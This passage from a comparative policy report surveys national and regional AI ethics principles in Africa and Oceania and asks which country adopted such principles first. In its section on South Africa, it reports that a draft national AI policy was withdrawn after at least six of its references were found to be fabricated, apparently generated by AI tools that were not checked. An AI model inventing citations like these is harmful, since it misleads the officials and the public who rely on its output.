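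Egypt's 2021 strategy is another possible example. The International Science Council (2026) says it focuses on building skills, using AI in the public sector and working with other countries, which again sounds like a list of goals. The text Egypt announced in 2020 was even shorter and consisted of a vision, a mission, some pillars and five priority sectors.

### Egypt: 29 guidelines with five labels

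The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) is five pages long. It has 13 general guidelines for everyone and 16 on implementation, mainly for organisations that develop, deploy or manage AI systems. The council labelled each guideline with the principle it thought most relevant.

| Principle | Guidelines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | People or organisations, never an AI system, bear final responsibility |
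| Fairness | 7 | Anyone whom a system harms can challenge the result |
| Security and safety | 5 | Humans can modify, stop or retire a system |
| Human-centredness | 4 | AI should not mainly replace workers, except in dangerous jobs |
| Transparency and explainability | 3 | Users have a right to know that they are dealing with AI |

The five principles appear only as labels, without definitions. The charter still meets the fourth condition, because it names the principles and its guidelines are clearly norms. Some guidelines appear under unexpected labels. For example, the rule that an AI team should include experts in the subject comes under accountability. Privacy has no label, and the rule that people must consent in writing to the use of their personal data comes under security and safety. Anyone who surveyed only the five names would wrongly conclude that Egypt had ignored privacy.

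The council drew on guidelines from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and several countries, including Singapore and Australia, but also added its own rules. Foreign companies that want to sell AI products in Egypt must train their models on relevant local data, respect the country's religious and social traditions, and test the product properly before launch. Developers should also consider how translation software and voice assistants affect local dialects and endangered languages.

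#### Whom does the charter bind?

The charter is not legally binding, although many of its guidelines use the word "must". The council called it a "soft launch" and a first attempt to interpret the international guidelines for Egypt. A foreign company that ignored the rule on local data would face no penalty under the charter, but consumer, data protection and cybercrime laws would apply to its product.

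The rules for government projects are likely to matter more, because a government can give its own ministries instructions without passing a law. Before starting an AI project, a public body has to assess its likely impact. If a ministry wanted to use AI to process benefit claims, for instance, it would have to ask:

- whether a cheaper, faster or more reliable solution exists
- whether it has enough suitable data, and whether the data cover all the groups concerned
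- whether the existing process works properly, since AI would make a broken one worse
- what the project would cost, including lost jobs
- how it would affect society and the environment

The ministry should then compare the result with what it could achieve without AI, and go ahead only if the benefits outweigh the costs. The communications ministry supervises these projects and reports on them to the council.

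The council said it also wanted to signal to investors, and to organisations that rank countries, that Egypt was ready for responsible AI. Egypt has since risen in one such ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. It came 51st out of 195 countries in 2025, 60 places higher than in 2019, with full marks for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*. This result is evidence that Egypt has produced policies, but not that ministries carry out the impact assessments.

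The Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression, an Egyptian rights group, is more critical in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026). It argues that Egypt's frameworks need concrete obligations that people can use to claim redress, not general references to rights. For example, the charter includes a right to challenge a harmful result, but it names no body to hear the challenge and sets no deadline.

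AFTE also found no information about who was consulted on the charter. AFTE says the charter is reviewed every two years, but the charter itself specifies annual reviews and promises a public consultation before each revision. There is no known version after 1.0, so the annual reviews either did not happen or led to no published changes.

#### The guidelines of March 2026 and the coming law

On 14 March 2026 the council released the National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI. The guidelines, prepared by the Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, have four pillars: institutional governance, governance throughout a system's life, stakeholder engagement, and society and sustainability (Digital Policy Alert's *Egypt*). The pillars are areas of work, so they do not obviously replace the charter's five principles. In July, AFTE was still treating the charter as a relevant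 national framework.

Egypt has national AI guidelines, which the OECD's online database classifies as active and non-binding (*Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, 2026). They apply to government, companies and individuals, and include questionnaires that help organisations prepare for future regulation.

The council also published a governance framework that sorts AI systems into four groups by risk:

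- **Red:** prohibited systems that threaten sovereignty or fundamental rights.
- **Orange:** high-risk systems, such as biometrics, which need checks both before and after launch.
- **Yellow:** systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, which need transparency and labels.
- **Green:** ordinary software, for which a voluntary code is enough.

Middle East AI News describes the checks on high-risk systems as mandatory, but it is unclear how the council could enforce them before parliament passes a law. The framework seems mainly meant to prepare for such a law. On 3 November 2026, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported in *مصر تعتزم إصدار قانون خاص بالذكاء الاصطناعى* (2026) that the government was finalising the wording of an AI law.

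Until then, AI in Egypt falls under more general laws. One exception is a 2022 law on financial technology outside banking, which includes rules on using AI to process consumers' data. A consumer finance company may therefore already have binding duties that a hospital or an employer does not.

### Mauritius: four headings, no legal obligations

The *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation, contain the full text of Mauritius's principles. The ministry launched the guidelines alongside a new national strategy but as a separate document, so they qualify for the strict count. They cover all sectors except the military, national security and counter-terrorism, and include foreign systems that affect people in Mauritius.

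The name FAIR comes from the four headings:

- **Fairness:** organisations should avoid unjustified bias, which does not always mean treating everyone identically.
- **Accountability:** each system needs somebody who answers for it, suitable human oversight, and a way for people to challenge its decisions.
- **Inclusiveness and integrity:** smaller companies and poorly resourced institutions should also benefit from AI, and its use should respect the law, data protection and security.
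- **Responsibility:** an organisation should keep monitoring a system after launch, and change or withdraw it if the risks become unacceptable.

As with Egypt's charter, the headings don't name everything covered. Transparency is part of accountability, and security is part of integrity.

The ministry wrote the guidelines for what it called a small, open economy with limited administrative capacity. It therefore expects more testing and oversight where a system could do more harm. A shop that uses AI to forecast sales would need to do little, while a hospital that uses it to choose treatments should document the system, supervise it and let patients contest the outcome.

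The ministry states that Mauritius's AI guidelines are not legally binding. TechCabal's *Mauritius’ new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* therefore gives the wrong impression of their legal force. The ministry does want the guidelines to shape later procurement standards, regulations and laws, so some of the principles could eventually become compulsory.

The guidelines are dated 2025, but the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reports that the launch took place on 9 April 2026. The later date is the better adoption date because that is when the government publicly presented the guidelines as its own. The ministry's AI Unit led the work, with technical and strategic support from UNDP. Such outside help does not disqualify a text if the government adopts it.

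The Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents* offers the strategy and the guidelines for download, but from a commercial web host rather than a government domain. UNDP's account of the launch makes it much less likely that the documents are unofficial.

### Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda: principles in bills and policies

Two African bills contain lists that readers could mistake for national AI principles. Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 lists five principles: the public good, safety, privacy and data protection, accountability, and diversity and inclusion. The bill would set up a society to advance ethical AI and robotics, and would require licences for working with these technologies. Okolo and Raji cite the text from the Robotics Society of Kenya, not a ministry. Critics called the bill's approach too narrow and warned that it had no effective means of enforcement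 and might hold back innovation.

Nigeria's bill on controlling the use of AI is one of four that the House of Representatives combined and passed at second reading on 3 December 2024. Its third section covers human rights, transparency, fairness, privacy, safety, non-discrimination and accountability. Okolo and Raji point out that, unlike the OECD principles, it omits sustainability and inclusive growth. The bill requires risk assessments but doesn't divide systems into levels of risk, so a spam filter and a system for diagnosing cancer could need similar assessments.

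Neither list includes bills, because a bill is only a proposal until parliament passes it. If Nigeria's bill became law with its third section intact, the country would enter the broad count on the date of adoption rather than in 2023, when the bill first appeared.

The national strategies and policies are better candidates, but each needs a close reading because a policy can promise ethics guidelines without stating any principles itself. Rwanda's policy meets the first condition because the cabinet approved it, and DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names Rwanda among the few African countries that have adopted a national AI policy. If the policy merely promises guidelines, Rwanda would count only from the date the government issued them, and it would then belong in the strict count as well. It is also unclear whether the references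 to ethics in Kenya's 2025 strategy are norms or plans.

### South Africa: a draft with invented sources

The 2022 count by Tidjon and Khomh put South Africa first in Africa on the strength of a research institute's text. In December 2026 its government still has no adopted principles. The official process went as follows:

- **April 2024:** the government held a national summit on AI.
- **August 2024:** it released a draft policy framework.
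- **25 March 2026:** the cabinet approved a draft national AI policy.
- **10 April 2026:** the communications department published the draft and invited comments until 10 June.
- **26 April 2026:** the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal.
- **12 June 2026:** an official notice withdrew the draft in its entirety.

The first two dates come from Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A later report on the same site gives March as the publication month, but March is when the cabinet approved the draft. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) cites the official gazette of 10 April.

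News24 found that several academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist, ITWeb reported. At least six of the 67 references were fabricated, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026), which suggests that the drafters used AI tools without properly checking the output. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) also attributed the withdrawal to the fabricated references.

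The draft would not have counted even without the false references, because the government had not adopted a final text. The department called it a "work-in-progress" and only an indication of its current thinking. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) lists five pillars: skills, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, cultural preservation, and human-centred deployment. Like the pillars of the 2024 framework, these mix goals with norms. Existing regulators would have supervised AI in their own sectors, much as in the United Kingdom.

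The cabinet also approved the withdrawal. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, said the new version should set robust national standards for the ethical use of AI (Acts Online's *Cabinet Approves Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026)). Before the scandal, the government had planned to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends in March 2027. That date now looks optimistic because there is no known replacement draft. The 2024 framework cannot serve as the policy in the meantime because it was also a draft.

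### What does the African Union ask of its members?

Ministers on the Executive Council of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Ghana in July 2024. Work began at the end of 2019, when the AU set up a group to study a common African position on AI.

The strategy is non-binding and covers five areas:

1. Making AI benefit African development, in government and business.
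2. Building infrastructure, skills and research.
3. Reducing risks through governance that respects human rights, inclusion and African values.
4. Cooperation between governments and industry.
5. Cooperation within Africa and with other regions.

Only the third area is mainly about ethics. The strategy's principles put people first and draw on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person's humanity depends on their relations with others. They therefore give more weight to AI's effects on a community, such as the erosion of a local language, than a list of individual rights would.

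The AU's treatment of risk also differs from the EU's. The EU AI Act sorts systems by how much harm they could do, while the AU distinguishes four kinds of harm:

- **Environmental:** electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of water.
- **System-level:** bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- **Structural:** unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI and disputes over intellectual property.
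- **Harm to African values:** disinformation, attacks on democracy, and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity.

The EU classifies AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, which determines the employer's duties. The AU's categories would prompt a government to look at discrimination against applicants, the effect on jobs and perhaps the system's electricity use, but they do not determine those duties. Okolo and Raji see the strategy as a foundation for a binding African agreement, which does not exist yet.

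DLA Piper describes the AU strategy as a call to action for member states and says South Africa's withdrawn draft is in line with it. It is hard to say how many governments have responded, because several of the 13 countries with a strategy or draft in July 2025 had acted before the AU strategy came out (Mauritius in 2018, Egypt in 2021 and Rwanda in 2023). Egypt's 2026 framework came after the AU strategy, but Middle East AI News traces it to standards from UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and international standards bodies.

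Egypt may in turn have influenced regional bodies. Its council wrote in the 2023 charter that the country was leading teams in the AU and the Arab League that worked on common ethical recommendations.

Like the OECD and ASEAN texts, the AU strategy does not by itself put any member state into either count.

### Countries without a set and countries still to check

South Africa is the only African country where the evidence shows that the government has no adopted set. For 51 others the question is open. They include the 11 with a strategy or draft, and these 40:

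- **North Africa:** Libya, Morocco and Sudan.
- **West Africa:** Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, the Gambia, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Sierra Leone and Togo.
- **Central Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Republic of the Congo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, and São Tomé and Príncipe.
- **East Africa:** Burundi, Comoros, Djibouti, Eritrea, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Seychelles, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe.
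- **Southern Africa:** Botswana, Eswatini and Namibia.

A country's absence from Okolo and Raji's list of 13 is weak evidence that it wasn't preparing an AI policy. The list omits South Africa, for example, whose government had released the draft framework almost a year earlier. Some of the 40 countries may have published something since July 2025, and Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe are the ones to check first.

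The check has to include documents in French, Portuguese and Arabic, because governments in countries such as Senegal, Benin and Angola may never translate a policy into English. The global index by Adams and colleagues would help, because their partners include the Local Development Research Institute in Kenya, but its data are too old to cover the launch in Mauritius or Egypt's new guidelines.

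## Which countries in Oceania have published principles?

Australia is the only country in Oceania with a confirmed free-standing set of AI principles. New Zealand probably belongs in the broad count because its 2025 national strategy relies on the OECD's principles, but this depends on whether the strategy states them as norms or only refers to them, which still needs to be checked. No Pacific island state has a confirmed set.

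| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, by the industry department | Draft 5 April 2019; adopted 7 November 2019; newer guidance 21 October 2025 | Eight: wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; accountability | Businesses and governments | Soft law; still in use inside government, with newer guidance for companies | Strict and broad |
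| New Zealand | National AI strategy, by the business ministry | July 2025 | Five, taken from the OECD | Mainly companies | Soft law; current | Broad, provisional |
| Fiji | Three AI frameworks for the civil service | In development in November 2026 | None adopted | Public servants | Proposed | Neither |

### Australia: what changed between April and November 2019

The Australian principles began as a discussion paper by Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. CSIRO (2019) announced the paper on 5 April. In it, Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) proposed eight "core principles" and a toolkit of practical measures, such as impact assessments and outside reviews. The public could comment until 31 May, and the industry department received about 130 submissions.

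*Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, the final list from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, appeared on 7 November 2019. It also has eight principles, but three of the headings are new.

| April draft | November text | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Benefits no longer have to exceed costs |
| Do no harm | No separate heading | Deception is now an example under human-centred values |
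| Regulatory and legal compliance | No separate heading | Dropped |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Adds the security of AI systems |
| Fairness | Fairness | Adds accessibility; no longer mentions training data |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | People "can find out" about AI, where the draft required organisations to inform them |
| Contestability | Contestability | Covers only significant impacts, but also those on groups and the environment |
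| Accountability | Accountability | Adds human oversight; no longer mentions unintended impacts |
| – | Human-centred values | New |
| – | Reliability and safety | New |

The wording also softened from "must", used in seven of the eight draft principles, to "should", used in all the final ones. Under the draft, a bank that used an algorithm to assess a loan application had to tell the applicant and explain what information the algorithm used. The final principle recommends only enough disclosure for applicants to understand when AI significantly affects them. Neither version was binding, so the change mattered mostly as a signal of what the government expected.

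The department attributed the revision to the submissions and to talks with experts. The OECD principles probably also influenced it, since they were published between the two Australian versions and contain a close counterpart to each of the three new Australian headings.

### Were the final principles too vague?

Privacy specialists made some of the sharpest criticisms. Anna Johnston of the consultancy Salinger Privacy and several colleagues told the department that the discussion paper misdescribed Australian privacy law, above all by treating consent as the main way to make using personal data lawful. If a hospital collected records to treat patients, for example, training a model on them is a secondary use, which the law forbids unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but asking every patient in a large dataset is rarely practical.

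Johnston also objected to the November text because its only suggestion for maintaining privacy was "appropriate data anonymisation". The first case study in the discussion paper supports this objection. In 2016, the government put supposedly de-identified health data online, and researchers identified individuals from it.

Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's digital office, called the principles a public relations exercise full of undefined "buzzwords". According to InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, the government described them as "aspirational", and two banks (NAB and Commonwealth Bank), Telstra and Microsoft agreed to try them. Shetler's criticism is fair for the headings, but the explanations beneath them are more specific in places. For example, systems that significantly affect a person's rights should be open to external review. However, the department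 let the threshold for a "significant" impact depend on context, so a company could largely decide for itself when people may challenge its system.

### Rules for agencies, advice for companies

In 2024 Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for AI assurance, the checks that show whether a public body's AI works properly and lawfully. BABL AI, an American auditing company, reports that the framework's practices follow the eight principles and include keeping reliable data and complying with anti-discrimination law. The framework covers only the public sector, so it is not a second set of national principles.

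In 2024, the Australian government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which had ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI. It also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, but left them out of the National AI Plan released on 2 December 2025.

The standard lasted about a year. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), published on 21 October, reduced the ten guardrails to six practices:

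1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The law firm Allens, in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), confirms that the guidance replaces the standard. The guidance also covers developers, whom the standard left out. It has a short version for small businesses and charities and a longer one for specialists.

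The longer version helps organisations decide how much care a system needs. For instance, they should ask whether its output has a legal or other significant effect on someone, and whether that person would find it hard to contest the result or get redress. A bank that uses AI to decide on home loans would answer yes to at least the first question, so it should test and supervise the system more closely. A shop whose software suggests when to reorder stock risks little more than a late delivery. The National AI Centre also lists existing laws that may apply, including consumer law if a system's output misleads customers.

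### Do the eight principles still stand?

The principles still stand, mainly as a standard for government, although the department's own page makes them look obsolete. Since 2 December 2025, the page has described them in the past tense, as principles that "guided" businesses and governments, and has stated that the October guidance "evolves" them. The National AI Plan has the same date, so the new wording was probably part of a wider reorganisation of AI policy. In its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, last changed in May 2026, the department aligns its own use of AI with the six practices rather than the eight principles it wrote.

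Other parts of the government have expanded their use of the principles. A revised policy on AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025, two weeks after the department changed its page. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), federal agencies must tell staff who design or introduce AI systems about the principles, and must assess the risks of any system covered by the policy against them before using it. The first new requirement began on 15 June 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency set the rest for December 2026. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

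The Australian Government Architecture, a catalogue of digital policies for agencies, still lists the principles, and the public service's training academy offers them as a resource. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says it follows them, but its statement links to a 2024 copy of the government's AI policy and may be out of date.

A company looking for current official advice should therefore start with the six practices, which moved to the government's site AI.gov.au in May 2026. A federal agency has to use both the principles and the newer policy. This distinction does not affect the strict count. Even if the government withdrew the eight principles, the six practices would probably qualify in their place, because a government body issued them as norms for AI across the economy.

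### Australia turns back towards legislation

The government's preference for voluntary guidance lasted only a few months after the plan. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027, and a new Office of AI to coordinate them. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) expects strict requirements for large data centres and stronger rights for artists. Five days later the government added a list of consumer priorities, including:

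- a duty of care for AI companies
- a second round of privacy reform
- rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.

A parliamentary committee went further in November, with more than 40 recommendations. One is for an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had already mentioned on 10 November. None of the recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and the content of the national standards is still undecided, so it is too early to tell whether the standards will reuse the 2019 principles.

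Australia's principles remain voluntary, though this is easy to miss in some databases. AGORA's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, an entry in an American collection of AI policies, gives 7 November 2019 as the date the government "enacted" them, and its machine-generated summary refers to what they require. A researcher relying on that label could wrongly conclude that Australia has had binding AI rules since 2019.

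### New Zealand: a charter, a framework and a late strategy

Surveys most readily cite *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand), which the AI Forum, a membership association, published in March 2020. It has five principles: fairness and justice; reliability, security and privacy; transparency; human oversight and accountability; and wellbeing. The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists the document among texts from governments and international bodies and identifies the AI Forum only in a footnote.

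The first official text was the Algorithm Charter of July 2020, led by the national statistics office. More than 20 public agencies signed it. They made six commitments, in short:

- **Transparency:** explain in plain language how algorithms inform decisions.
- **Partnership:** honour the Treaty of Waitangi.
- **People:** consult those whom an algorithm affects.
- **Data:** understand the data's limits and manage bias.
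- **Privacy, ethics and human rights:** have algorithms reviewed regularly for unintended effects.
- **Human oversight:** offer a contact for questions and a way to appeal.

An agency first rates how likely an algorithm is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. The charter is compulsory for signatories only where the risk is high. For example, if the welfare ministry used a model to identify school leavers who might need support, a mistake could deprive a young person of help, so the ministry would have good reason to apply the charter in full.

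The charter is not a national set of AI principles, because it covers only the agencies that signed it and applies to algorithms in general, including ones too simple to be called AI. Tidjon and Khomh may still have counted it in their 2022 ranking. They credit New Zealand with 11 principles, which is the sum of the AI Forum's five and the charter's six. If they did add the two together, none of the 11 came from a national set.

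In early 2025 New Zealand's government published a Public Service AI Framework, which has five principles based on the OECD's and also applies only to public bodies. The first text for the wider economy was the national AI strategy of July 2025, which the business ministry released with voluntary guidance for companies. The strategy mainly aims to persuade firms to use more AI, and it relies on existing laws and the OECD principles instead of new regulation. New Zealand would therefore enter the broad count in 2025, whereas a survey using the AI Forum's text would give 2020. The guidance for companies could also put New Zealand in the strict count if it states the principles as the government's own.

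### What the Treaty of Waitangi adds

The British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. New Zealand governments now treat it as the basis of a partnership between the Crown and Māori, so signatories to the Algorithm Charter promise to build a Māori perspective into how they develop and use algorithms.

This goes beyond a rule against discrimination, because Māori in New Zealand have a claim to take part in the decision itself, even if the resulting system would treat everyone equally. That claim has limited practical force, since the charter is voluntary and courts can generally enforce the Treaty only where Parliament has written it into a law. Australia's fairness principle protects people from unfair treatment based on race, among other things, but none of the country's eight principles mentions Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

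Māori interests in data are also collective, whereas most AI principles treat privacy as an individual matter. If a company trains speech software on recordings of the Māori language, the community could object that an outsider controls and profits from its language, even if every speaker agreed and nobody can be identified. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, responded to this problem by building its own speech recognition and licensing its data under terms based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

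Te Mana Raraunga, a network for Māori data sovereignty, set out six principles in 2018, including authority over data, collective benefit and guardianship. Neither count includes them because they come from a network outside government and concern data in general. But they address who should have authority over data about a whole people, which Australia's list does not.

### The Pacific island states

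Papua New Guinea has been writing digital laws, but not yet AI principles. In August 2026 it was consulting on three bills covering data protection, cybersecurity and digital credentials, according to SC Media's *Papua New Guinea seeks feedback on digital ID overhaul and new laws* (2026). The data bill would require the encryption of biometric data and allow fines of up to one million kina. These rules would protect people whose faces or fingerprints an AI system processes, but they are not specifically about AI, so they would fail the third condition. The country is worth checking again because its government is also discussing AI governance with Australia, according to Telecompaper's *PNG and Australia review progress on digital partnership initiatives*.

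Fiji is closer to publishing something. On 20 November 2026 its communications minister, Ioane Naivalurua, said that the government was developing an AI policy, a competency framework and a governance framework for the civil service (IANS's *Fiji develops frameworks to guide responsible AI use in public service* (2026)). They are meant to support ethical standards, transparency and accountability. Like New Zealand's framework, they would apply only to government, so Fiji would need another text to cover the whole country.

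Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu have no confirmed AI principles. Nobody has systematically searched these governments' websites. The global index is less useful here than elsewhere because none of the seven organisations that worked on it with Adams and colleagues is based in the Pacific islands.

Oceania has no confirmed regional list of AI ethics principles. Pacific ministers signed the Lagatoi Declaration in Port Moresby in August 2023, but it deals with digital development in general.

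### Twelve documents, two countries

Australia and New Zealand have produced at least twelve documents that a survey of AI ethics might include. The Australian ones are the discussion paper, the eight principles, the assurance framework, the safety standard, the policy for agencies, the October 2025 guidance and the National AI Plan. The New Zealand ones are the AI Forum's principles, the Algorithm Charter, the public service framework, the strategy and the guidance for companies.

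Only one of Oceania's 14 UN member states is in the strict count, or 7% geographic coverage, although twelve documents would average almost one per country. Confirming New Zealand's entry would bring the broad count to two countries, or 14%. Both percentages would be slightly lower if the total also included the Cook Islands and Niue, which govern themselves in association with New Zealand.

Most governments in Oceania have published no official AI principles. But about 70% of the region's people live in Australia or New Zealand, so most people live in a country that has, or probably has, such principles.

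## Which country was first, and in what order did the others follow?

Japan adopted the first confirmed national set of AI principles on 29 March 2019. South Korea had begun writing an ethics charter for robots twelve years earlier, so it comes first if unfinished texts on related subjects count. The table shows which country was first under each of four rules, from the loosest to the strictest.

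| Rule | What counts | First country | Text and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any related text | Publicly backed ethics texts on robots or AI, finished or not | South Korea | Draft robot ethics charter, March 2007 |
| AI only | Official texts about AI itself, even a bare list of proposals | Japan | Eight proposed principles, April 2016 |
| Draft allowed | Complete guidelines on AI, even if labelled a draft | Japan | Draft guidelines for developers, 28 July 2017 |
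| Formally adopted | Texts that pass the five-part test | Japan | *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, 29 March 2019 |

### Did South Korea ever adopt its robot charter?

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy said it hoped to publish guidelines on relations between humans and robots by the end of the year. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described this as possibly the first government-backed ethical code for robots. A task force of 12 was still drafting the charter that May, according to Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007).

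The charter probably never became official. *A Proposal of the Ethical Guideline for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a study by Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, concluded that the effort had missed its goals, including proposing the charter at an international conference of the engineers' association IEEE. The institute blamed officials for dominating the work and undervaluing experts, and said that engineers, social scientists and policymakers had not cooperated enough. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) still listed the charter as a draft.

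Korean law provides a legal basis for a robot ethics charter, but this doesn't show that the government issued one. A 2008 act on intelligent robots has an article headed "Enactment of charter on intelligent robot ethics", which is still in the October 2025 version (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The decree that implements the act has articles on the charter's content and on a robot ethics advisory committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

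*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, in a summary of research by Danit Gal, describes South Korea's charter as existing policy that was "revised in 2016". The draft may have been revised that year, when the Go program AlphaGo renewed Korean interest in AI policy. But the charter has no known date of adoption, so South Korea counts as first only under the loosest rule.

### Britain's rules for robots

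The oldest finished text is British. Two public research councils brought together experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences in September 2010. The group wrote five rules, which one of the councils put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint them with commentary. In short:

1. Nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
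2. Humans are responsible for robots, which should comply with existing law, including on privacy.
3. Robots are products and should be safe and secure.
4. Manufacturers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots, unlike Asimov's fictional laws, which robots must obey. For the fifth rule, the group suggested a public register like the one for cars, so that someone injured by a delivery robot could look up whom to ask for compensation.

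The group meant the rules to inform debate, not to serve as laws. Winfield (2011), who co-wrote them, called them a draft in *Revisiting Asimov*. A 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated them. But they came from research councils, they are about robots, and there is no sign that the government adopted them for the country.

Bryson (2016), another co-author of the British rules, goes much further in a note added in 2023 to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, saying that Britain had come up with the OECD's five AI principles in 2011, "in a slightly different order". This is an exaggeration. Four of the British rules have a rough counterpart among the OECD's headings (human rights and the rule of law, safety, transparency, and accountability), but the OECD has no principle on weapons, and none of the five British rules is about inclusive growth. Even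 a perfect match would not show that the OECD's experts had used the British text.

### Germany's rules for automated driving

Germany was early to publish final rules that its national government set out to implement. The transport minister appointed a 14-member commission that included lawyers, philosophers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop. It presented 20 rules for automated driving on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

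BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) says the authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human drivers. If a crash is unavoidable, the software should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. It must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought that programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries might be justifiable, but that nobody could standardise a true choice between one life and another.

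The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A survey that includes rules for a single sector would place the German rules more than five weeks ahead of Japan's draft guidelines. But the German rules do not apply to other uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic software, so they are not a national set of AI principles.

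### Japan's three years of drafts

Japan proposed eight principles for AI research and development when it hosted the G7's digital ministers in Takamatsu in late April 2016. The handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. It also calls for an international guideline and refers to the OECD's earlier guidelines on subjects such as privacy. The OECD adopted its AI principles three years later.

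An advisory conference at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications expanded the list to nine principles in its draft guidelines for developers. The ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) dates the draft to 28 July 2017. The conference wrote the draft for international discussion rather than as rules for Japan, so Japan ranks first under the "draft allowed" rule only if a draft written for that purpose counts.

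A year later, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) extended the work to the use of AI. One reason was that an AI system may keep learning and changing after release, so developers cannot deal with every problem in advance. In March 2019, ministers adopted a separate set of principles, written for society as a whole.

Four other countries could still displace Japan as the first to adopt principles:

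- **South Korea, April 2018.** The science ministry and two partners released guidelines based on publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, call these Korea's first official AI-related ethics principles. They cover "intelligent information technology", which combines AI with data and networks, so they fail the condition that a set must be about AI. Someone who considers this just another name for AI would put South Korea first.
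- **Mauritius, November 2018.** Its AI strategy would win under the broad count if it contained named norms, which seems unlikely.
- **Singapore, January 2019.** Its framework would come first if two guiding statements are enough to make a set.
- **Denmark, March 2019.** Its strategy appeared in the same month as Japan's principles and matters only for the broad count.

Singapore has the best claim of the four, because a national regulator issued its framework as a finished text about AI.

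### The worldwide timeline

Each country appears in the timeline once, under the year its government first adopted principles. South Korea is therefore listed under 2020, although it replaced its principles in August 2026.

| Year | Confirmed | Provisional | Added to strict count | Added to broad count | Added including provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Japan (29 March), China (17 June), Australia (7 November), Malta (after 9 August) | Singapore (January), Denmark (March) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
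| 2020 | United States (17 November, broad only), South Korea (23 December) | Norway (January) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | – | Brazil (April), Türkiye (August), Chile (October), Colombia, Thailand | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | Jordan (3 August), United Arab Emirates (December) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
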